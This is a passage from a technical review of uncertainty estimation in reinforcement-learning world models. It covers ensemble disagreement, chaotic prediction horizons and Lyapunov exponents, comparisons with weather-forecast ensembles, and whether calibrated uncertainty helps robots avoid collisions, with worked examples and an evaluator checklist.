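Over 5,000 rollouts for each type of model, Berger and colleagues also found that the world model systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Its reward predictions were accurate when it received a new image at each step. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar region is also the region of high reward, because a trained agent spends most of its time doing the task well. For example, when an imagined cheetah drifts back into a gallop, the model predicts the reward for galloping.

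Another possible cause is that the agent, which learned inside the same model, learned actions whose reward the model overestimates. Either cause would produce rewards that are too high. Testing the model with an agent trained elsewhere would help separate them, because that agent could not have adapted to this model's mistakes.

### Where disagreement is useful anyway

Several methods that rely on disagreement outperform methods that don't. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use disagreement among an ensemble of small predictors to estimate where a world model is reliable. They reward the agent for exploring places where the predictors disagree, and exclude unreliable imagined rollouts from its training. They report better results than earlier methods in the driving simulator CARLA, the DeepMind Control Suite, Atari games, and a maze that tests memory.

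Berger and colleagues cite this method among those that assume disagreement still reflects the error in long latent rollouts. The two sets of results are compatible. Exploration requires detecting which real situations are unfamiliar, and Berger and colleagues agree that disagreement does this well. Filtering depends heavily on what happens after the first unfamiliar step. In the example of the cheetah on its back, a filter that dropped only the steps with high disagreement would keep the imaginary gallop that follows, while one that ended the rollout at the first such step would remove it.

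Aghabozorgi and colleagues keep all the imagined steps but give uncertain ones less influence on the agent's training. If σ is the spread of the predictions, each imagined transition gets a weight of

w = 1/(σ + 1)

and each real one gets a weight of 1. On 40 simulated control tasks, the method learned faster overall than strong competitors. It solved 8 of the 14 tasks in a set for humanoid robots, compared with 5 for the best competitor. On a task in which a humanoid learns to run, a variant with all the weights fixed at 1 learned more slowly, and early in training it could do worse than an agent that used no world model.

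On the running task, the weights could be high at the very start, although the models had hardly learned anything. They then dropped, and rose again as the agent gathered data. The uncertainty was therefore too low when experience was scarcest, and only later began to fall as it should. One likely reason is that newly initialized networks tend to give similar outputs, since none has yet learned to predict large changes. A researcher who compared only the earliest and latest checkpoints could miss that uncertainty rose and then fell.

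The fall also depended on the type of model. Aghabozorgi and colleagues repeated the experiment with world models that predict a single bell curve for the next state. If a foot may either slip or grip, the centre of that curve lies between the two outcomes, where the foot never ends up. The weights from these models stayed relatively flat during training, even though the agent was gathering experience in these runs too, so more data alone did not make the spread shrink.

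The success of the method doesn't show that σ has the right size. Two transitions with σ of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.5 and 0.25, so the first has twice the influence of the second. If every σ were ten times too small, the weights would be 0.91 and 0.77, and the first would have only about 1.2 times the influence. A designer who tunes the method on each task may compensate for such an error without noticing it. That could have happened to some extent here, because the rollout length was chosen for each task.

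The conditions also made it easier for disagreement to keep up with the error. The rollouts always started from real states and lasted at most eight steps, which gave disagreement little time to fall behind. The models received physical measurements instead of images, so they had no image-based latent state of the kind that Berger and colleagues found to drift. Aghabozorgi and colleagues list control from images as future work.

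The comparison with fixed weights doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from σ distinguishing good predictions from bad ones. Because every uncertain transition gets a weight below 1, the method also reduces the overall influence of imagined data, which could help on its own if the world model is often wrong. A third variant that gives every imagined transition the method's average weight would separate the two effects.

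## What should happen beyond the chaotic horizon?

More experience can make every one of a world model's one-step predictions more accurate, but in a chaotic system even a tiny error grows so fast that the exact future soon becomes unpredictable. Beyond that horizon, the prediction error stays large however long the model trains, so it is unclear whether the model's uncertainty there should still fall.

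### How fast a small error grows

Two copies of a simulator can start from almost the same state and end up in very different ones. This is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate it with a simulated walking figure controlled by a trained agent. They changed the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees, and after 50 steps the runs had clearly diverged.

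The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which such a gap grows. If two runs start a distance d₀ apart and are dₙ apart after *n* steps, then

λ = (1/n) × ln(dₙ/d₀)

for a very small d₀ and a large *n*. At λ = 0.2, the gap grows by a factor of e^0.2, or about 22 per cent, at every step. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks. A system is chaotic if λ is positive but the motion stays within bounds, as a running robot's joint angles do.

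Because of those bounds, the gap stops growing once it is about as large as the motion. Young and Pugeault therefore started with gaps of 0.0001, shrank them again every 10 steps, and averaged the growth over 1,000 steps. The table shows some of their results for agents trained with DreamerV3. The last two columns follow from the exponents.

| Task | Exponent per step | Steps for a small error to double | Growth over 24 steps |
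|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, swinging up | 0.015 | 47 | 1.4 times |
| Cheetah, running | 0.034 | 21 | 2.2 times |
| Walker, running | 0.135 | 5 | 25 times |
| Walker, walking | 0.161 | 4 | 48 times |

The exponent depends on both the agent's behaviour and the robot's body. When the agent took no actions, the exponent was 0 in every task. Young and Pugeault also trained agents with a penalty on the spread between three imagined rollouts, which favours predictable behaviour. For a walker that only had to stand, the penalty lowered the exponent from 0.169 to 0.065, and the walker still earned almost the same reward.

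### How far training can move the horizon

If an error starts at e₀ and grows at the rate λ, its size after *n* steps is e₀ × e^(λn). The chaotic horizon *T* is the depth at which the error reaches a chosen tolerance Δ. Setting e₀ × e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/e₀)

Suppose λ is 0.2 and we can tolerate an error of 10 centimetres in the torso's position.

| Starting error | Horizon |
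|---|---|
| 1 cm | 11.5 steps |
| 0.04 cm | 27.6 steps |
| 0.0016 cm | 43.7 steps |

Each 25-fold reduction in the starting error extends the horizon by ln(25)/0.2, or about 16 steps, so training can extend the horizon only logarithmically. If the error falls like 1/√*N* with the number of observations *N*, as it does in a table of counts, a 25-fold reduction takes 625 times as much data.

Better training also reduces only part of the starting error. The encoder may misjudge the cheetah's position because it has not learned enough, but also because a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels leaves out some detail, which more training data cannot recover.

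A learned model also makes a new error at every step. Suppose each has size e₁ and they all push in the same direction. After *n* steps, they add up to

e₁ × (e^(λn) − 1)/(e^λ − 1)

At λ = 0.2 and a large depth, the accumulated error equals what a single starting error of 4.5 × e₁ would produce, so the horizon comes about 7.5 steps sooner than with a single starting error of e₁. The horizon still grows logarithmically as the model improves. Without chaos (λ = 0), the errors add up to *n* × e₁ and the horizon is Δ/e₁, so a model with errors 25 times smaller has a horizon 25 times as long.

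### A limit that better measurements cannot extend

Under the horizon formula, any future state can be predicted if the starting state is known accurately enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere. Errors in small weather features grow much faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to the larger features. No single λ applies, because smaller errors grow faster.

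Suppose an error the size of a storm takes four days to ruin a forecast of the large-scale weather, an error half the size of a storm takes two days to double, an error a quarter the size of a storm takes one day to double, and so on. However small the first error is, the forecast is ruined within eight days, because 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … never exceeds eight. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this finite limit the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which the growth rate does not depend on the size of the error.

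Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the often-quoted two-week limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. More recent critics argue that Lorenz's 1969 model can't give a reliable limit because it leaves out important processes, and Lorenz later acknowledged this. In detailed simulations that include those processes, errors level off after about 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

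The simulated cheetah has a few rigid parts, and fewer than twenty numbers describe its state. Unlike the atmosphere, it has no sequence of ever smaller and faster motions, so the ordinary horizon formula should suit it better than Lorenz's finite limit.

### What to predict past the horizon

Past the horizon, a good forecaster should report the long-run distribution of states. After a hundred imagined steps, a model may still be able to predict that the cheetah is galloping, but not which foot is on the ground. It should then assign each phase of the stride a probability equal to how often it occurs in a gallop. Weather forecasters do the same when they give the usual range of temperatures for a day three months away.

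This distribution also determines where the prediction error levels off. Suppose the height of the torso varies during a gallop with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, which is a variance of 25. Far past the horizon, the imagined and real heights are like two independent draws from the same distribution. Their average squared difference is the sum of their variances, 25 + 25 = 50, which gives a typical error of 7.1 centimetres. A model that always predicted the average height would have a typical error of 5 centimetres, because only the real cheetah's height would vary.

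For an ensemble of *M* predictions, the formula s² × (1 + 1/*M*) gives twice the variance s² when *M* = 1 and approaches s² as *M* grows.

Squared error therefore favours a blurred prediction. An image that averages all the phases of the stride has a lower expected pixel error than a sharp image of one phase, although no real cheetah looks like the average. A fair comparison of squared errors between single sharp rollouts and averaged ones has to allow for this factor of two.

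If the squared error of single rollouts levels off above twice the variance, the model's long-run distribution is wrong. For example, if the torso in imagined gallops were 4 centimetres too high on average, the squared error would rise by 16, to 66. More or better training could remove that extra error, even though the exact future would still be unpredictable.

A calibrated model can have large errors at this depth. If it predicts the average height with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, its uncertainty matches its error, and more experience should not reduce either.

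### Knowing the rule but not the state

Suppose a pointer on a dial doubles its angle at every step, with the angle counted from zero again after each full turn. Its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69. A model could learn this rule almost perfectly from a million observations. But if its estimate of the starting angle is uncertain by a thousandth of a turn, the uncertainty grows to two thousandths, then four, and after ten steps the pointer could be anywhere.

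The model then has almost no uncertainty about the pointer's next move from any given angle, but its prediction of the angle 24 steps ahead is completely uncertain. With experience, uncertainty about the one-step law should fall towards zero, while uncertainty about the distant state should stay large because it depends on how precisely the starting angle is known.

Suppose an uncertainty estimate at step 24 falls during training while the error there stays the same. The estimate is wrong if it is meant to describe how far the imagined state may be from the real one, but it can be correct if it only describes how well experience supports the move from step 23 to step 24.

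LucidWM's doubt is a one-step estimate. So is the disagreement in the published code for the four-legged robot, because that code restarts all five predictors from their average at every step. Wen and colleagues multiply the one-step values along a rollout to calculate trust, but the result does not measure chaos. If the model had learned the dial's rule so well that every doubt was at the minimum of 0.01, trust would be 1 at any depth, although the prediction after ten steps would be worthless.

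The model can estimate its uncertainty about a distant state by running many rollouts from slightly different starting states, with the same actions in each, and measuring their spread. The starting states should differ by about as much as the model's actual starting error. For the dial, a thousand starting angles within a thousandth of a turn would cover the whole dial after ten steps. If the rule is still uncertain, the model can also vary it between rollouts, for example by using a different ensemble member for each.

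This works only if small differences grow at the right rate inside the model. If its imagined states drift back to familiar ones, as Berger and colleagues suspect, the rollouts may converge even while the real futures move apart.

### How weather forecasters compare spread with error

Weather forecasters have long used this method. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current weather. Forecasters check such an ensemble by comparing its spread with the error of its mean at each lead time (the number of hours or days ahead), averaged over many starting dates. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the spread and the error rise together and level off at the usual variability of the weather.

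Weather models that learn from past data now match or beat physics-based ones on many measures of accuracy, but small errors grow differently in them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that in 2023, Selz and Craig made tiny changes to the starting state of one such model, Pangu-Weather. The resulting differences grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on their size, whereas in a physics-based model they grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In a 2026 follow-up, Selz and Craig found the same shortcoming in several other designs.

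Some newer models learn to produce an ensemble. Developers often train them with a score that takes the average distance between the members and the real outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between members. An ensemble of identical predictions therefore scores worse than one with a realistic spread. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on a five-day forecast from June 2021, using 50 members for each.

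For patterns about 4,000 kilometres across and larger, the spread in wind speeds grew realistically in all four models. At about 400 kilometres, three started with as much spread as the physics-based ensemble and stayed there, as they should. The fourth, NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth as much. Its spread should have grown quickly to the same level, but it fell in the first hours and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues used a single starting date and compared the spread with another ensemble's spread instead of with the forecast error, so their results do not show how well calibrated the models are.

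Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the slow growth to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested this with Lorenz 96, a simple mathematical system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained networks with the same design and loss on different versions of the data. The network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the system's Lyapunov exponents fairly well. A network trained on only the slow variables, at every tenth time step, had an exponent about an eighth of the true value, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times as accurate.

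Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that predicts 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that predicts one hour at a time gave them for only 2.0 days, but its errors grew rapidly, more like those of a physics-based model. The hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, each with its own error, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the hourly version reproduces the true butterfly effect, partly because its spread at the smallest scales grew larger than is physically possible.

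A learned model can therefore forecast well and still misrepresent how predictable the world is. With an exponent eight times too small, the horizon formula gives a horizon eight times too long. This problem matters most for very small starting errors. When the starting differences were large, the spread grew at similar rates in learned and physics-based models. A learned ensemble could thus have a realistic spread for today's starting errors but still exaggerate the benefit of more precise measurements.

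### Is the starting state wrong, or the model?

Vonich and Hakim tested predictability by searching for better starting states for GraphCast, another learned weather model. They adjusted each starting state step by step to minimise the difference between the forecast and the weather that had actually followed. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86 per cent. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, with adjustments based on 32 days of later weather, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

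Vonich and Hakim first limited the search to 14 days, because longer forecasts needed finer adjustments to the starting state than 32-bit numbers could represent. They used 64-bit numbers for the 32-day search. Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method uses the weather that followed to choose the starting state.

Vonich and Hakim consider the results a challenge to the two-week limit. But the version of GraphCast they used has a one-degree grid, about 110 kilometres at the equator, so it does not resolve the small motions that Lorenz's argument depends on. The adjusted starting states could also compensate for GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim used them in Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in error was 21 per cent, on day four, which suggests much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

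*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that a correction to GraphCast's weights with relatively few adjustable parameters improved forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state did. Many combinations of the two worked about equally well, so a better forecast does not show whether the original error came from the starting state or the model.

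They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Otherwise, only GraphCast's weights could change. The gap between the two models' average error reductions narrowed from 64 to 10 per cent, while GraphCast's forecasts improved about as much as before. A change that helps two different models is more likely to correct a real error in the starting state, though two models trained on the same weather records can share mistakes.

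### Is the cheetah's 24th step past the horizon?

In the cheetah experiment with six checkpoints, Wen and colleagues place step 24 past the point where the dynamics become chaotic and write that "no amount of training makes the prediction right". They report that at every checkpoint, the model's uncertainty was higher at step 24 than at any other step shown. However, they do not report a Lyapunov exponent or any other measurement of the horizon, and seem to have inferred its location from the error at step 24, which stayed high as training went on.

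A persistent error is weak evidence of chaos. In *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh and Ravindran (2022) compared two kinds of world model, a standard neural network and one with the equations of mechanics built in. They used seven simulated systems without ground contact, such as pendulums and carts carrying linked poles. On the most chaotic system, a cart with three linked poles, the standard model's total error over 16 imagined steps was 18.3. The other model's was 1.4, although it had trained on a quarter as much data. Someone with only the standard model could have blamed chaos for an error that came mostly from the model.

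The exponent that Young and Pugeault measured for a running cheetah also makes chaos a doubtful explanation for a 25-fold growth in error by step 24. At 0.034 per step, a small starting error would only slightly more than double by then. Growing 25-fold would require an exponent of 0.134, about four times as high. New errors at every step would contribute more to the total. If they all had the same size and direction, they would add up to 24 times the one-step error without chaos and about 36 times with the measured exponent. Most of the error at step 24 would then come from the model's own mistakes, which more training might reduce.

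This estimate is rough, for several reasons:

- Young and Pugeault's agents reacted to the changed state, whereas Wen and colleagues gave the model a fixed list of actions. Without the agent's reactions, the gap could grow faster or slower.
- An exponent is an average, and a gap may grow much faster than average when a foot hits the ground.
- If one imagined step covered two simulator steps, a small starting error would grow fivefold by step 24 instead of doubling.
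- Pixel error can level off early, once the imagined legs no longer overlap with the real ones.

The last checkpoint came after 180,000 simulator steps, whereas Young and Pugeault trained their DreamerV3 agents for a million. The model may have needed more training.

Chaos would not explain the high uncertainty at step 24 either. If the imagined cheetah is still galloping normally by then, its next move should be as familiar to the model as it was at step 1, even if the real cheetah is in a different phase of its stride. The high uncertainty suggests that the imagined states had become less familiar, or that step 24 happened to fall on a harder movement, such as a landing. The experiment used only one stretch of running, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

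Doubt at step 24 could also have fallen considerably and still been higher than at any other step at every checkpoint. That wouldn't be a fault, because doubt describes the support for a single transition.

### How to tell chaos from too little data

The simulator makes it possible to test for chaos without involving the world model:

1. Save the simulator's state at the start of the 24 steps and make a hundred copies, each with a small random change to the joint angles and velocities. The changes should be about as large as the world model's error in estimating that state.
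2. Run the same recorded actions in every copy, and measure how far apart the copies are at each step.
3. Repeat this with changes ten times smaller, and from many other starting points.
4. For comparison, measure how far apart two randomly chosen moments of the recorded running are.

If the copies at step 24 are as far apart as states from random moments, the step is past the horizon for a model with that starting error. If they are still close together while the model's prediction is far off, the error comes from the model. The smaller changes show whether a more accurate starting state would help. With λ = 0.2, copies that start with a tenfold smaller change should take 11.5 steps longer to reach the same distance.

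The copies have to run in the simulator, not the world model, because a learned model's Lyapunov exponent can be far too small, as it was for the networks trained on Lorenz 96. Adjusting the model's starting state until its rollout matches the recording would not settle the question either, because the adjustment could hide errors in the model.

A second test uses world models trained on increasing amounts of data, with the same number of weight updates. For each model, researchers would record the one-step error and the depth at which the error reaches a fixed tolerance. If errors only add up, reducing the one-step error by a factor of 25 should make that depth 25 times greater, for example 250 steps instead of 10. In a chaotic system with λ = 0.2, the same reduction would add only about 16 steps.

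The same models could be used to check whether each uncertainty estimate behaves as it should. If step 24 is past the chaotic horizon, uncertainty about a single transition should keep falling as the data grow, but the spread of many imagined rollouts at that step should level off at the spread of real runs.

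## Is matching prediction error enough for good decisions?

Even if a world model's uncertainty matched its prediction error at every depth and for every kind of movement, an agent couldn't rely on that uncertainty alone to identify dangerous actions. The model could correctly predict a disaster, and its uncertainty would then be low.

In this invented example, a wheeled robot chooses between three routes, and its model's uncertainty estimate matches the model's real prediction error on each. A negative gap means the predicted path runs into the obstacle.

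| Route | Stated standard deviation of position | Predicted gap to nearest obstacle | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at a wall | 1 cm | −20 cm | almost 100% |
| Close past a post | 8 cm | 10 cm | 11% |
| Across an open, slippery floor | 30 cm | 300 cm | almost 0% |

The most dangerous route has the least uncertainty and the safest has the most, so a planner that avoided uncertainty and had no other information about obstacles would drive into the wall.

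Calibration still matters for the second route. The 11 per cent is the chance that a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 8 centimetres carries the robot more than 10 centimetres towards the post. If the model's estimate had been 4 centimetres, the planner would have calculated a risk of only 0.6 per cent. But an estimate of prediction error doesn't include the gap to the post, which the planner also needs to calculate the risk, or the harm a collision would cause, which it needs to make a decision.

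### Penalizing disagreement in a navigation task

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested whether disagreement can warn of collisions. A simulated robot has to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. Its lidar uses beams of light to measure distances of up to 5 metres in 32 directions, but does not directly measure how the obstacles are moving. An episode ends when the robot hits something, reaches the goal or has taken 200 steps.

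Wang trained four world models on the same 200 episodes. At each step, a planner used one of the models to compare 50 candidate sequences of ten actions, and chose mainly by how close each sequence would end to the goal. Wang tested each model on 200 further episodes.

| World model | Squared error at ten steps | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Latent state, similar to PlaNet's | 0.72 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.90 | 38% |
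| Equations of motion with a learned correction | 1.18 | 18% |
| Fully learned | 1.47 | 14% |

The ensemble was the second most accurate model but had by far the most collisions. When Wang trained the fully learned model on 400 episodes instead of 25, its squared error fell by a factor of 3.4, but its collision rate fell only from 16 to 14 per cent.

One explanation is that an error does not affect the choice if it is the same for every candidate. A model that overestimates the cost of all 50 sequences by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Wang argues that hidden features of the environment often cause such errors, because these features affect every sequence from the same starting point in a similar way.

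Wang then kept the model and planner fixed and added a penalty for risk to the planner's cost. Each condition used the same 200 combinations of start, goal and obstacles. The penalty was based on one of four signals:

- the disagreement along the imagined rollout;
- the output of a small network trained on about 50,000 pairs of states and actions, each labelled with whether the next step ended in a collision;
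- the number of imagined steps before an obstacle comes within 0.4 metres;
- the smallest lidar distance along the rollout, calculated from the obstacles' current positions.

| Weight of the penalty | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |
| AUC for collisions | 0.60 | 0.97 | not given | 1.00 |

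The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the signal is higher for a random collision case than for a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Disagreement had an AUC of 0.60, only a little better than chance, and collisions became more frequent as the penalty on disagreement grew.

Over about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. According to Wang, the models can predict a moving obstacle well once the lidar has detected it, so their predictions agree. They disagree more in open areas where they have little data. The penalty therefore pushes the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps where their predictions agree.

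All four models had passed a calibration test based on reliability diagrams, so good calibration on average did not prevent the collisions. But the test did not check the size of the disagreement, so the study doesn't show how a correctly scaled disagreement would have performed.

### What the collision figures can support

The rise from 26 to 34 per cent is 16 more collisions in 200 episodes, and Wang reports no significance test for it. If the two sets of episodes were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The episodes were paired, so a paired test could give stronger or weaker evidence. It is safer to conclude that the penalty failed to reduce collisions than that it increased them. At the highest weight, the difference between disagreement (34 per cent) and the collision predictor (14 per cent) is much clearer, with a *p*-value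 below 0.0001.

A larger limitation is that the planner's basic cost included the distance to the goal and the size of the actions, but not obstacles. Disagreement therefore had to replace a collision cost, as in the example of the three routes. Wang did not test whether disagreement would help a planner that already had a collision cost.

The comparison also favours the distance signal, which uses the obstacles' positions. A collision is defined as a distance of almost zero, so the signal's AUC of 1.00 is unsurprising. The collision predictor doesn't need the obstacles' positions, but it has to learn from recorded collisions, which are easy to collect in a simulator and expensive with a physical robot.

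Wang limits the claim to tasks where the agent cannot observe everything and a small change in its action can turn a safe path into a collision. Wang writes that in fully observable tasks with smooth dynamics, more accurate models lead to better plans and uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly. Other kinds of task would require redesigned distance signals, and Wang did not test any of the signals on camera images.

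### Where better uncertainty has improved decisions

In 2019, Malik and colleagues reported that recalibrating a world model's predictions helped an agent learn HalfCheetah, a running task, with half as many samples as the leading method of the time. They also tested recalibration on a simpler problem, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and favours those with a high upper estimate of the reward. On census data, recalibration raised the total reward over 2,000 choices from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200. It made almost no difference on two artificial datasets that satisfied the algorithm's assumption of linear rewards, so it seems to have helped mainly where the model's assumptions were wrong.

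Malik and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model gives the correct average reward for a fixed way of behaving, but calibration alone isn't enough for choosing between actions. Suppose half of the jumps always end in a fall and the others never do. A model that predicts a 50 per cent chance of falling on every jump can be calibrated, but the agent can't use its predictions to work out which jumps to avoid. They acknowledge that a calibrated model can be useless in this way.

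Those experiments measured reward, whereas Wen and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could help an agent recover when it went the wrong way. In a maze, they repainted the far half of a dead end after training, then ran the same agent twice with the same random seed. In one run, the agent turned around whenever its uncertainty stayed above a threshold for three frames. It turned at step 24 and reached the goal at step 190. In the other run, its uncertainty did not affect its actions. It circled the room until step 262 and reached the goal at step 362.

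This result comes from a single pair of runs and depended on which room was repainted. Uncertainty rose because the walls looked unfamiliar, and the room also happened to be a dead end. If the goal had been in the repainted room, the same rule could have turned the agent away from the goal.

Their test in the game Crafter is stronger because it covers 50 random seeds of 1,000 steps each. At every step, one trained agent imagined eight 15-step futures and took the first action of the highest-scoring one. Weighting the scores by trust changed the choice at 43 per cent of steps. Deaths fell from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps (*p* = 0.041), or from about 204 to 190 in total. The median life grew from 236 to 253 steps.

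That improvement is small, but it shows uncertainty helping in a different role from the one it had in the navigation task. In Crafter, trust adjusted a score that already included the imagined rewards and the critic's estimate of later rewards. An agent that dies earns no further reward, so the score probably partly reflected danger even without trust.

### Setting an alarm threshold from familiar data

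Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, combine uncertainty with an explicit danger signal. Their safety filter overrides a robot's usual controller when the controller's next action looks unsafe. The filter learns inside a world model how close the robot would come to failure even if it acted as safely as possible from that point on. A failure is either a state that a classifier trained on labelled accidents recognizes as a failure, or a step where several predictors disagree by more than a threshold.

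They set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data and doesn't assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve or any other particular shape:

1. Set aside trajectories of the same kind as the training data.
2. For each one, find a level that the uncertainty stays below for most of the steps, say 95 per cent of them.
3. Sort these levels from lowest to highest. With *N* trajectories and an accepted false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the level at position (1 − α)(*N* + 1), rounded up.

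With 99 trajectories and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th-lowest level. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, its level is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is at or below the threshold is at least 95 per cent.

This guarantee assumes that the old and new trajectories are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Steps within a trajectory are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before, so Seo and colleagues calibrate with whole trajectories. The assumption can still fail if the robot starts to behave differently, which the filter itself may cause by overriding the robot's actions.

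Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee only limits false alarms on familiar trajectories. It doesn't ensure that any particular share of unfamiliar ones will trigger the alarm. An uncertainty estimate made of random numbers would satisfy the same guarantee without helping to detect unfamiliar trajectories. The threshold is also calibrated for a single checkpoint. If further training halved every uncertainty value, the old threshold would be too high, and the alarm might miss situations that used to trigger it.

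They tested the filter on a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row covers 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar states only | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| Both | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Both, with chance included in the uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% |

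When the filter used uncertainty as well as known failures, the failure rate fell from 30 to 20 per cent. The success rate rose by only four points, because the arm ran out of time more often. The filter also overrode 38 per cent of actions, up from 7 per cent. The version in the last row had the fewest failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. In a separate test, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded failures on a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga. The tower fell less often with the combined filter than with the one that used only known failures.

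In the third row, uncertainty alone reduced failures from 41 to 28 per cent, which appears to contradict the navigation study. The difference in training data probably explains this. The filter's model was trained only on successful attempts, so any failure was unlike its training data. In the navigation task, every training episode contained obstacles, so being close to one was not unusual.

Learning from accidents can make a world model's uncertainty a worse warning of them. If designers add crashes to the training data, the model should predict crashes better and become less uncertain about them, but the crashes will be just as harmful. An alarm that responds only to unfamiliar situations would then miss more crashes.

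Seo and colleagues point out that their guarantee applies to detecting unfamiliar transitions, not to the safety of the whole system. A model can also make wrong predictions in familiar situations.

### Gaps in the data, and averages that hide them

Detecting unfamiliar situations is most useful when a model's errors come from missing data. Hansen and Wang argue that missing data explains hallucination, in which a world model's rollouts look fluent but drift from the real dynamics. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on their 427-hour dataset and identified three kinds of hallucination: perceptual, action-marginalized and scene-diverging. They report that three signals they developed accurately predict where the model will fail.

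They then used these signals as a reward for collecting new data, and as few as 50 real trajectories were enough to adapt the model to an unseen environment. They conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". That goes too far if it covers every error that looks convincing, because a model of the wrong type can be wrong even where it has plenty of data. Rewarding an agent for going where its model is likely to fail could also be dangerous on a physical robot, because it might lead the robot to the edge of a staircase.

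Rare hazards also have little effect on an average. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of world-model safety that a good average calibration score can hide severe overconfidence in rare, dangerous states. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions with 95 per cent intervals, and 100 of them are for moments just before a collision. If the intervals contain 9,455 of the 9,900 ordinary outcomes and 45 of the 100 dangerous ones, overall coverage is exactly 95 per cent, but coverage for the dangerous moments is only 45 per cent.

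The survey also proposes a measure called decision-critical error. A prediction error is decision-critical if it changes something that matters for safety, such as which plan the agent selects or whether it considers a plan feasible. A 2-centimetre error is decision-critical if it makes a blocked doorway look passable, while a 30-centimetre error in the middle of an empty room may not be.

### What a safety evaluator should check

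A match between uncertainty and average error is evidence about the model. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from evidence about the plans it leads to, about the agent's behaviour, and about its operation over time. Together with the experiments above, their recommendations suggest these further checks:

- Test whether the signal predicts harm. Compare it just before recorded collisions with its value in safe situations, including safe ones that are unfamiliar. Wang suggests rejecting any signal with an AUC below 0.65 or a correlation with the outcome weaker than 0.3. These limits are rules of thumb, but disagreement in the navigation task failed both.
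- Measure calibration separately for each type of hazard, each depth and each level of severity, and report how many cases each group contains. A group with only a few collisions cannot show that the model is calibrated for them.
- Give the model and an independent simulator the same set of candidate plans from the same starting state. Count the plans that the model calls safe and the simulator does not, and measure how much worse the model's choice is than the best safe plan. If the set contains no safe plan, even a perfect ranking will not help. The survey's authors recommend this protocol but say that nobody has yet established it as a standard.
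- Change only the action and check that the predicted future changes correctly. A model that predicts the same outcome for braking and accelerating may produce convincing images, but a planner cannot use it to avoid a crash.
- Run the agent with and without the uncertainty signal, in both cases with an explicit cost for harm. Count collisions, near misses, interventions and unfinished tasks, because an agent can avoid every collision by refusing to move. If 300 independent episodes pass without a collision, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent.
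- Measure whether the warning comes early enough. Doubt rose a median of four steps before the cheetah's falls, which helps only if the robot can still recover in four steps. Two alarms can have the same AUC even if one of them usually sounds too late.
- Repeat the tests after every update, because the calibration and alarm threshold of the previous version may no longer be valid.
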